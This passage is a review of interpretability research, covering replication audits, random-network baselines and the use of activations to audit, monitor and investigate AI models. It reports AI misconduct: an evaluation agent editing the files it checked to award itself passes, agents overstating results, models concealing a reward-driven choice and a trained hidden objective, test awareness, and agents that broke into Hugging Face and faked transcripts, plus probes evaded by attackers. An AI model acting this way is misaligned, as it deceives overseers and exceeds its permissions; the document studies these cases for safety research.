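| Arora and colleagues | ICML 2026 | Whether circuits made of neurons are sparse | Yavuz tested a related claim on other tasks |

Arora and colleagues' study is the only one in the table that has appeared at a major conference. Shone and Dunlap's study, from a different organisation, supports Goodfire's general conclusion, but it uses a different model and measure, so it is not a replication. They also test neurons as detectors of harmful text and as auditing tools.

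The cat-and-car neuron is therefore *reinterpreted*, though the new interpretation comes from one of the people behind the old one. It is still unclear whether most neurons in language models have a single function, and the planned labelling study will settle this only if it includes the right control.

A shuffled comparison would distinguish the two theories. Researchers would take neurons with at least two jobs and show judges two pairs of jobs, one from a single neuron and one from different neurons in the same layer. The pairs should match in how rare the jobs are and how often they occur together, because superposition tends to combine things that seldom coincide. Judges would choose the more closely related pair without knowing which came from a single neuron. They should pick the same-neuron pair about half the time if superposition has packed unrelated things together, and much more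 often if neurons grow by recursive generalization. By Cammarata's estimates, a random sample of 1,000 poles would contain about 70 with two related jobs and 20 to 40 that nobody yet understands. The unexplained ones must stay in the sample because they are the most likely to involve superposition.

The same judges should assess descriptions written from one dataset and tested on another, using both predictions and interventions. A description that is right about both what activates a neuron and what the neuron writes should predict how the model's answer changes when the neuron's value is replaced with its value from a different text. Yavuz's neurons for capitals would have failed this test.

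It would also help to run the new agents on GPT-2 XL, the model whose neurons scored poorly in 2023. If the agents can read its neurons too, the old tools caused the poor scores. If they can't, the models have changed, and a later design change could make neurons hard to read again.

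## Audits of many papers and proposed standards of evidence

Researchers mostly retest findings that are famous or that they already doubt, so these retests show how findings fail but not how often. Measuring the failure rate requires counting failures across a whole body of work. Several groups have made related counts, but none has yet measured exactly that rate.

The simplest counts, such as those by Atrey's and Moshkovitz's teams, show how often researchers test their explanations. About 68 of the 617 conference papers in Moshkovitz's sample reported a study with people, a low share for a field that often promises to make models understandable to their users. But these counts only show whether researchers tried to test an explanation, and an untested explanation may still be correct.

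### Thirty projects and a checklist

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, went further and ran the code. They built MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that reads a project's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments and answers a list of yes-or-no questions. The agents check coherence, for example whether the conclusions match the recorded results. For reproducibility, they check whether the code runs and whether a fresh attempt gives the same numbers. A few more questions cover whether the finding extends to a new model or a new example.

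They tried it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability. Ten were repositories from human research, including the one for ROME, a fact-editing method. AI agents produced the other 20. In ten of these, the agent tried to recover a known result, such as the indirect-object circuit, and in the other ten it explored an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

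The 90% figure combines human and AI work, but it implies a minimum for the human part. More than 90% of 30 means at least 28 projects, so at most two had no reproducibility failure. At least eight of the ten human repositories must therefore have had one. Other results are available separately:

| | Human research | AI agent, known result | AI agent, open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all checks passed | 78.9% | 75.0% | 75.7% |
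| Projects that reported uncertainty or significance properly | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Time a person needed to check one project | 3.35 hours | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours |

People did only slightly better than the agents overall, but much better at reporting uncertainty. Of the 30 projects, 24 (80%) failed the check on reporting uncertainty, which accounts for the whole coherence figure. All the failures to generalise were in human repositories, and Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to code written for one model design.

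### What a failed check means

The 90% figure is so high partly because the reproducibility part of the list has about ten checks, and a project can fail any of them. If each project had a 75% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, about 94% of projects (1 − 0.75¹⁰) would fail at least one of ten checks. MechEvalAgent also ran every evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run.

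Some of the checks have little to do with whether a finding is true. One penalises repetitive code, and on that check MechEvalAgent and human judges agreed only 30–40% of the time. Another fails any block of code that stops with an error, even though the AI researchers often fixed the error in the next block. In the repository for a study of how language models track characters' beliefs, one file would not open because its closing brackets were missing. This makes the experiment harder to rerun, but it isn't evidence that the experiment was wrong.

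Missing code is a more serious problem. A repository for a method of erasing concepts from a model lacked the code for two sets of results in the paper, one from probes and one from attacks on the method, so outsiders would have to rewrite those experiments before they could check them.

Reruns sometimes gave different numbers. An AI agent studying how a model predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, while the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The rerun made the circuit look better, but the result still counted as a failure because the two numbers differed by more than 5%.

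The most damaging failures were conclusions that contradicted the project's own results. One agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the indirect-object circuit, although its version of the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, so it leaned slightly towards the wrong name. Another claimed that a circuit was important, although removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts. Bai and colleagues suspect that such agents partly repeat what they remember from published papers. These failures are reasons to distrust the agents' reports, but not the human studies that the agents were imitating.

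Passing a generalisation check is also weak evidence, because a finding needs to work on only one new example and MechEvalAgent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset.

Three of the researchers checked the projects by hand, with one person per project, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more that the human checkers had not. The failures it missed included a neuron's score of +0.13 that came from a single translation task instead of the average over all tasks. No independent judge decided which of the 51 were real, although the same three people rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was supposed to be checking so that it could award a pass, and the team had to restrict its access.

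### Wording that goes beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues audited the language of papers rather than their code. They sorted methods and claims into three levels. The lowest level covers correlations between an activation and a behaviour such as refusal. The middle level covers the effect of changing the activation on how often the model refuses. The highest level covers individual cases, such as whether the model would have refused a particular prompt if the activation had been different. It also includes claims that a component is necessary or is the only mechanism. A claim has a gap if its wording belongs to a higher level than the method used to support it.

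An audit of 185 claims from 50 papers found a gap between claim and evidence in 99 of them (53.5%). Most of these claims were one level too high for their evidence, as when researchers patch some activations and then write about "the circuit" as if there could be only one. Papers about circuits had the highest rate, averaging 64% of claims, compared with 35% in applied work. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere in the papers, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the problem.

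The result depends heavily on how one reads ordinary verbs. The coding rules put "encodes" at the highest level, so a probing study that claims a model "encodes" plurals has a gap of two levels. But the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer researchers for their own papers lists "X encodes Y" as an example of the lowest level, which would leave the same study with no gap. Reclassifying 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional verbs or the word "the" lowered the overall rate to 47%.

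A language model did most of the coding under human supervision. When the same model repeated the work with a fixed prompt, it found gaps in only 41.9% of claims. The rules treated "may encode" the same as "encodes", but the coders noted explicit hedges in only three of the 99 cases.

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that findings are untrustworthy, and one of their examples supports this warning. A paper they used to calibrate the coding claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, which was more than its methods could show, yet several groups had replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues also recorded whether anyone had replicated each claim, but the part of their analysis script that would compile those results is switched off. It would be useful to know whether strongly worded claims fail to replicate more often than others.

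### No replication rate for neurons

None of these audits retested a random sample of claims, so there is no representative replication rate for claims about neurons. Bai and colleagues chose projects to cover three kinds of work, and only one of their ten human repositories, a catalogue of neurons in GPT-2, was mainly about single neurons. The replication tracks at BlackboxNLP and NeurIPS can't provide a representative rate either, because participants choose what to retest, and some may choose a claim because they expect it to fail.

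To estimate a replication rate, researchers could list every claim about a single neuron in a year's conference papers, draw a random sample, fix the criteria for success and report every outcome, including retests they could not finish. If half of 100 claims replicated, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. With ten claims, it would be about 31 points, too wide to be much use.

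They would also have to choose which models to use. Trott points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and laboratories build them for their own purposes. A survey would therefore need to report separately how often claims hold in the original network and how often they hold in others.

### The salmon in the scanner

Some proposed remedies can be adopted before anyone knows how often findings replicate. The best known is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that a standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions. Scanners measure activity at many points, and the analysis tested each one without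 correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 points and a 5% threshold, chance alone produces about 500 false positives.

For interpretability, the counterpart of the dead fish is a network with random weights. Researchers run their whole analysis on the trained network and on many random copies, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

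If three of 100 random copies match the trained network's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes in BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes in 100 random copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

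The third example was more favourable to the trained network. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the map coordinates of places from their names. The model's initial word embeddings already explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end. Training had therefore added some information about location, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

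These probes used whole layers. Searching through single neurons involves far more tests, and a simple correction for that number soon becomes impractical. With n random copies of the network, p cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so correcting for the nearly 37,000 neurons in BERT would require about 740,000 copies. Comparing the best neuron in the trained network with the best neuron in each random copy requires only 20 copies for a 5% threshold.

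Other baselines take even less computation. Researchers can shuffle the labels or rotate the activations without training anything, and they can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already stored. Choosing the right baseline is harder. Critics of Adebayo's test for saliency maps showed that a random network may respond to the same object as a trained one for good reasons. The layers of BERT that failed the parts-of-speech test may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is present in the initial word embeddings. Failing such a test means only that researchers have not shown that training added anything.

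### When better statistics are not enough

Margins of error don't help us choose between explanations that all fit the data perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. Two parts of a network, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A always gives the right output, as does one containing only B or one containing both. No amount of further data of this kind would distinguish between these three circuits.

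A different experiment distinguishes the circuits. When A is forced to be 1, the real network outputs 1 whatever the input, but the circuit containing only B still outputs X, which is wrong when X is 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both parts.

In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish between rival explanations. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that survives their tests, not just one. Reporting them all is honest, but for circuits in language models the list could be very long, and a reader might learn little from it.

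### Saying what should carry over

A claim is also easier to test if researchers say which parts of it, such as a component's function, position or timing, should hold in other networks. Trott's five kinds of correspondence are meant to help them do so.

In Trott's own study, the previous-token heads appeared at about the same time, though slightly earlier in larger models, where they also developed faster and became stronger. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low and rise at around the same step will be highly correlated. The study also measured only where the heads attend, not whether they affect the model's predictions.

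Researchers would still have reason to predict the circuits in a new model even if automated tools could soon find them. Trott argues that they would need a theory to describe how models differ. Outsiders also can't run such tools on a closed model, so they can only extrapolate from open ones.

### Deciding in advance, and testing on common ground

Psychologists adopted preregistration, which fixes the analysis before anyone sees the results, after many of their findings failed to replicate. It takes little effort and helped in the audit of causal wording, where Joshi and colleagues decided in advance that agreement between seven language models should exceed 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement on the wording of claims was 0.56, and they reported that it had missed the target. Without the target, readers might have thought 0.56 was good enough.

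But preregistration can commit researchers to the wrong measure. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes an imaginary model that reads patients' descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. Researchers identify the important components by their effect on the probability of the label "urgent". An auditor then measures the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", and finds that several of those components have no effect or the opposite effect. The researchers' result would have been just as wrong if they had registered their measure in advance. The preregistered flip-rate study of the indirect-object circuit shows how much results can depend on the choice of measure.

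Shared benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same tasks, including some with known answers. Benchmarks also need baselines, because Korznikov and colleagues found that largely random dictionaries scored almost as well as trained ones on some standard tests. Some researchers would judge methods only by whether they help with a practical task. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in real use. A benchmark should therefore include some data that differ from those used to develop the method.

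### Review that stays open

Peer review usually ends when a paper is published, but much of the useful criticism comes later. For example, a researcher applied a stricter test to the indirect-object circuit after it was published and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, this result appeared in a comment on LessWrong, where someone who read only the original paper would not see it.

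The paper proposes a public platform where anyone could attach a failed replication, a partial result or a correction to a claim at any time. The platform would link each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If one of these turned out to be false, the platform would warn people who follow claims that depend on it. In the dispute over group multiplication, such links could have shown early where the two accounts made different assumptions. Over time, the community would turn the most useful criticisms into guidelines. Biologists did something similar in 2001, when they agreed on the minimum information that researchers should report about experiments measuring gene activity.

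Nobody has yet tested the platform, and it would be useless without regular contributors. Checking other people's work takes time and brings little credit. As an incentive, the paper proposes a public portfolio of reviews that researchers could show to employers, but this works only if employers value it. The paper also suggests that language models could help to judge how well users argue for their votes. MechEvalAgent tends to give a pass in unclear cases, which is a reason to be careful with that idea.

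### Paying for replications

Paying people to replicate findings would be more direct. Second Look Research aims to publish open replications of interpretability and AI safety work in one place. Its results could provide a replication rate for the field if it chose papers at random and published every outcome. If it chose the most suspicious papers instead, it might catch more errors, but its failure rate would be a poor estimate for the rest of the field.

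The workload looks manageable. At 3.35 hours each, one person could check 100 human repositories in about two months, using the same checklist as Bai and colleagues. A proper replication, with new data or newly written code, takes longer. If it took 25 hours on average, 100 replications would keep one person busy for about 15 months. Difficult cases and large models would add to the work, and closed models would remain inaccessible.

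A replication may also fail because the replicator made a mistake. Replicators can reduce this risk by asking the original researchers to comment on the set-up before the experiment begins. AI agents could do some of the early work, since MechEvalAgent needed only about an hour for a human-written repository. But people would still have to check its verdicts, because it missed 20 of the 87 failures human reviewers found.

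### Room to explore

The usual objection to these standards is that a young field needs freedom. If researchers had to run baselines and estimate uncertainty before reporting an odd neuron, many would never report it, and nobody else could follow it up. Those proposing the standards largely agree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* says that the field benefited from its free-form start, and it proposes only minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge. It also warns that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

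The exemption is reasonable but easy to abuse, because researchers can call almost any weak study exploratory after the fact. Exploratory findings also tend to lose their caveats as other papers cite them. A fairer standard would require more evidence for a finding as people rely on it more. Someone who posts about an odd neuron would only need to say how they found it and what they haven't tested. Anyone who later builds a method on that neuron should first check that the neuron beats a random baseline and still behaves as described on new data.

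## Interpretability evidence in decisions about AI safety

AI companies already use interpretability to look for problems before they release a model, to explain incidents and to monitor deployed models. Some people hope it will also help certify models as safe. The consequences of a mistake depend on the use. In the table, a false positive is a suspected problem or cause that isn't real, and a false negative is a real one that nobody notices.

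| Use | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting what to investigate | Researchers waste hours or days | The problem stays hidden unless another method finds it |
| Explaining an incident | The developer fixes the wrong thing | The real cause remains, and the incident can happen again |
| Monitoring a running model | Work stops needlessly, and reviewers start to ignore alerts | A harmful action goes ahead |
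| Certifying that a model is safe | The developer holds back a safe model | The developer releases a dangerous model, and people trust it |

A method that produces ten leads, nine of them false, can still be worth using if each lead takes only an hour to check. A method with that error rate would be useless for certification, because people treat a certificate as permission to stop checking.

### Leads from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

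Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it with a tool that turns activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a written explanation takes the place of the list of features. One copy of the model receives a single activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A second, shortened copy reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. If its attempt is ĥ, the score is

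FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many texts. Always guessing h̄ scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained versions reached 0.6–0.8.

The score does not reward explanations for being true or readable. In early experiments, some runs began producing garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to come from the words' meaning.

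The tool's clearest success concerned early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The tool's explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. The explanations provided a good lead because anyone with access to the data could confirm the fault without trusting them. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stricter test of whether they caused the behaviour.

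Another case raised the possibility of deception. The researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, the model had worked out the answer in advance. Deception appeared in the explanations only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. They then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, and again found that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 before using the tool. That supports the account of the arithmetic, but features for numbers can't show whether the model meant to mislead the user.

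The explanations also contain invented details. One explanation of a passage on Korean history cited a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which they could read, and the patterns may not hold for claims about what the model believes. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that the tool could hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to detect. This would be a serious problem if the explanations were used to certify that a model is safe, but it matters less if they are used as leads that somebody will check.

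Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. They repeated the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit with Opus 4.6 and found signs of a planned "rabbit" at the newline. They then replaced "rabbit" and related words in the explanation with "mouse" and words related to it, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time. The result extends Anthropic's earlier finding to another Claude model. However, the edited text contained the word "mouse" and may simply have made that word more likely.

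A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, which made odd answers much more likely. Because the edit did not name any number, this result is better evidence that the explanation had captured information the model was acting on.

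### Whether a model knows it is being tested

An audit can be falsely reassuring if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in over 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about monitoring, reports that Anthropic's researchers then steered the model away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. With some of these directions, the model took the misaligned action in up to 8–9% of cases, though the rate was 0–5% in most settings. Steering with random directions had no such effect.

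Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents this as an exemplary success for the field and gives the rate as roughly 8%, near the top of the range. The main difficulty, which the paper also notes, is that steering may cause bad behaviour as a side effect instead of uncovering it. Steering with random directions is a useful control, but a direction for "this is a test" might also carry some of the model's general caution. Anthropic's own interpretation was mild. Even at its worst, the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%, and the researchers thought recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

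Fraser-Taliente's team looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the explanation for any of them referred to a test. The share of aware responses exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the team checked whether the measure changed when it should. The share rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the share fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the changes were within the noise. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

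These are good reasons to think that the measure tracks awareness, but the percentages mean little by themselves. If each token independently had a 0.5% chance of being counted, 22% of responses would count as aware with 50 tokens (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) and 39% with 100. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the measure found less awareness than the model had openly expressed. The 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage, and even the explanations for tokens next to it did not mention a test. A high reading is therefore worth following up, but a low one doesn't show that the model was unaware.

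### Explaining an incident

Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. The team had long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts. It now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of incidents such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

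Such an explanation is a claim at the highest and most demanding of Joshi and colleagues' three levels. If investigators say that an agent attacked a website because it believed the site was a simulation, they imply that it would not have attacked without that belief. To test this, they would have to replay the same moment and change only the belief, much as experimenters replayed Pong with the opponent made invisible. They would need the model, the full transcript and a copy of the agent's environment.

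Outside investigators had little interpretability evidence in the best-known case so far. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their main evidence was the agents' shared message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

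They do not seem to have used the models' activations. Henry searched the report's 91 pages and OpenAI's own 51-page report, and found no instance of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in either. A word search could miss a probe described in other terms, but METR could not run the model mainly responsible, so it could not record new activations from it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't run the model either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it an internal prototype that was never meant for release.

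The transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents had looked for ways to fake or delete them, and METR found that about 7% of those it assessed contained successful small-scale fakery. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that the investigators had analysed the transcripts using an AI model that was responsible for some of the bad behaviour.

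The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks investigators need. They should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. A more thorough investigation would also need experiments that remove parts of the training data. All of this would be useful even to investigators who don't use interpretability, and most interpretability experiments require the ability to run the models.

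The incident is also weaker evidence for interpretability than it may appear. OpenAI says that its monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If that's true, an existing tool that reads only text could have raised the alarm.

### Monitoring a running model

The argument for monitoring activations is that written reasoning may soon reveal less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops, and that how well many of them work now is poorly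 understood.

OpenAI already monitors activations inside the company. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its monitoring system, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people. A hypothetical example shows why a company might want several layers. Suppose its agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A probe that catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones produces about 10,009 alerts, nine of them real. If a reviewer then keeps 90% of the real alerts and rejects 99% of the false ones, about 108 remain, eight of them real, and people can read that many.

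But if the reviewer checks only the actions that the probe flags, it can't catch a harmful action that the probe missed. The probe, as the first layer, should therefore be set to miss few harmful actions, even if it also flags many harmless ones. The arithmetic also holds only if the two layers make unrelated mistakes, which a company would have to check.

Some recent results suggest that activations contain usable warning signs. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire has a financial interest in this result, as it does in its neuron studies.

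In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons in open models as detectors of harmful text. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without labelled training examples. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages. They usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they are easier to interpret. Because they don't need such examples, the neurons are attractive for detecting new kinds of harm that nobody has collected examples of.

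A monitor's error rates can change when the model changes or when someone tries to evade the monitor. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe's detection rate fell to zero, though the attackers needed either access to the probe or control over training. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, therefore recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Even if it misses many things, it can still be useful if it catches some that the other layers miss.

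### A hidden objective and a known answer

Researchers rarely know the right answer when they audit a real model. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking other researchers, who had not been told what it was, to find it.

The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's replies during training. The study listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor can easily notice the chocolate, but to win, the auditor has to discover that the target is using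 what it learned about reward models to exploit their errors.

In an earlier version of the test with AI agents as auditors, a sparse autoencoder helped them win only if its training data included the invented documents. It may have worked mainly as a way of searching the training data for passages that pointed to the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente's team made the test harder by training both a sparse autoencoder and the new text-writing tool only on general text. Agents with the text-writing tool could find the hidden objective without any access to the training data, but the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. In a typical win with the text-writing tool, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate and read explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models.

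This is good evidence that the tool can uncover something a model conceals, but the researchers had advantages a real auditor would lack. They trained the tool at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the tool's explanations mentioned particular habits but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules, because the old ones gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable, but it favoured the kind of evidence their tool produces.

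Agents that could use a simpler method, searching the target's original training text, also did very well. They often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the new tool was close to a distraction for them. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, but it was particularly good at connecting a known habit to the reason for it.

Shone and Dunlap used neurons for a similar purpose. They compared each neuron in a retrained open model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had hidden. The method requires a copy of the model from before the retraining, which outsiders have for many open models but not for closed ones.

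### Usefulness as a measure of progress

The auditing game is what Google DeepMind calls a proxy task, a test on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can measure yet. In December 2025, its mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would judge methods by how well they do on proxy tasks. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its reasoning, and develop complicated ones only when those fail.

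The team's main argument comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity scores without knowing how small the error had to be for the autoencoders to be useful. It learned more by testing whether a classifier built on a few features worked better on unfamiliar data, as it should if the features were closer to the model's own concepts. For the most part, the classifier did not work better. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, too, sparse autoencoders were no better at suppressing test awareness than a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts.

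Google DeepMind acknowledges that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only to thoughts like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a careful liar. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review on LessWrong, broadly supports the new approach but describes misleading proxies as the approach's main risk, because the harder people optimise a proxy, the less it tends to reflect the real goal.

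A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* worries instead that researchers who must justify each project by its expected impact may never make discoveries like Newton's or Darwin's, because neither man could have predicted how his work would change the world. The team's plan allows research driven by curiosity, but suggests limiting it to about two weeks before researchers look for a task on which to test their findings.

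Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracking single molecules. A model's weights fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to follow must omit nearly everything, including the rare cases where risks often arise. They also cite the field's record, including saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Finding the components involved in one task took months, and those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

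The claim that no finding has stood the test of time is too strong. Other groups have repeatedly found induction heads, and the wave patterns in networks that add have also held up. But neither finding has made a deployed model safer, so the record still supports the narrower complaint about the return on investment. The argument about size is easier to answer when the goal is to explain a single fault, because the explanation can be short, as it was when the cause was mistranslated training examples. It is much harder to answer for a safety certificate, which has to cover rare cases too.

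Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and to use them to control the model. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 closely matches this approach. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from complete reverse-engineering as their main aim, so the critics and the laboratories disagree less about what to do next than the titles of their publications suggest.

### When a known answer is not enough

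When a tool only suggests leads, success on a test with a known answer can substitute for a replicated mechanism. Somebody will check each lead, so it matters little why the tool works. The same is true of a monitor, provided that the test resembles real use and the developers repeat it for every new model to confirm that the detection rate replicates.

Investigators who use an interpretability tool to explain an incident need evidence from that incident. Even if the tool identified the right cause in nine out of ten test games, it could be wrong this time. The best check is to change the supposed cause and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

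Certification is harder still because it depends on what a search fails to find. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that a tool finds 90% of the objectives that researchers implant and never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing in a new model, the chance that the model has a hidden objective is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

But objectives that arise by accident may be harder to find than implanted ones. If the tool finds only 30% of them, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that the model has such an objective only from 10% to 7.2%. We can't tell from the auditing game which figure is right, because the researchers planted every objective in it.

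Tests of behaviour alone have a similar limit. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 100 about one time in 20. At that rate, it would misbehave about 30,000 times in a million uses. The 3% bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in the trials, which researchers doubted about Sonnet 4.5.

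A replicated mechanism could help people predict where a tool ought to fail, but it would not be enough to certify a model. Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each reverse the same answer, so switching off one known route to bad behaviour may leave another intact.

Evidence from inside a model can more easily refute a claim of safety than establish one. Shone and Dunlap examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. One clear case of surviving knowledge refutes the claim that a model has forgotten it, but to support the claim, researchers would have to rule out every place where the knowledge might remain.

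### What outsiders can check

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, thinks talk of verifying companies' safety claims is premature because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) asks outside investigators to produce their own evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means. Companies could also learn from one another's methods, and scientists could tell a rigorous investigation from a lenient one. Cotra admits that the Hugging Face report fell somewhat short of this standard because it described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

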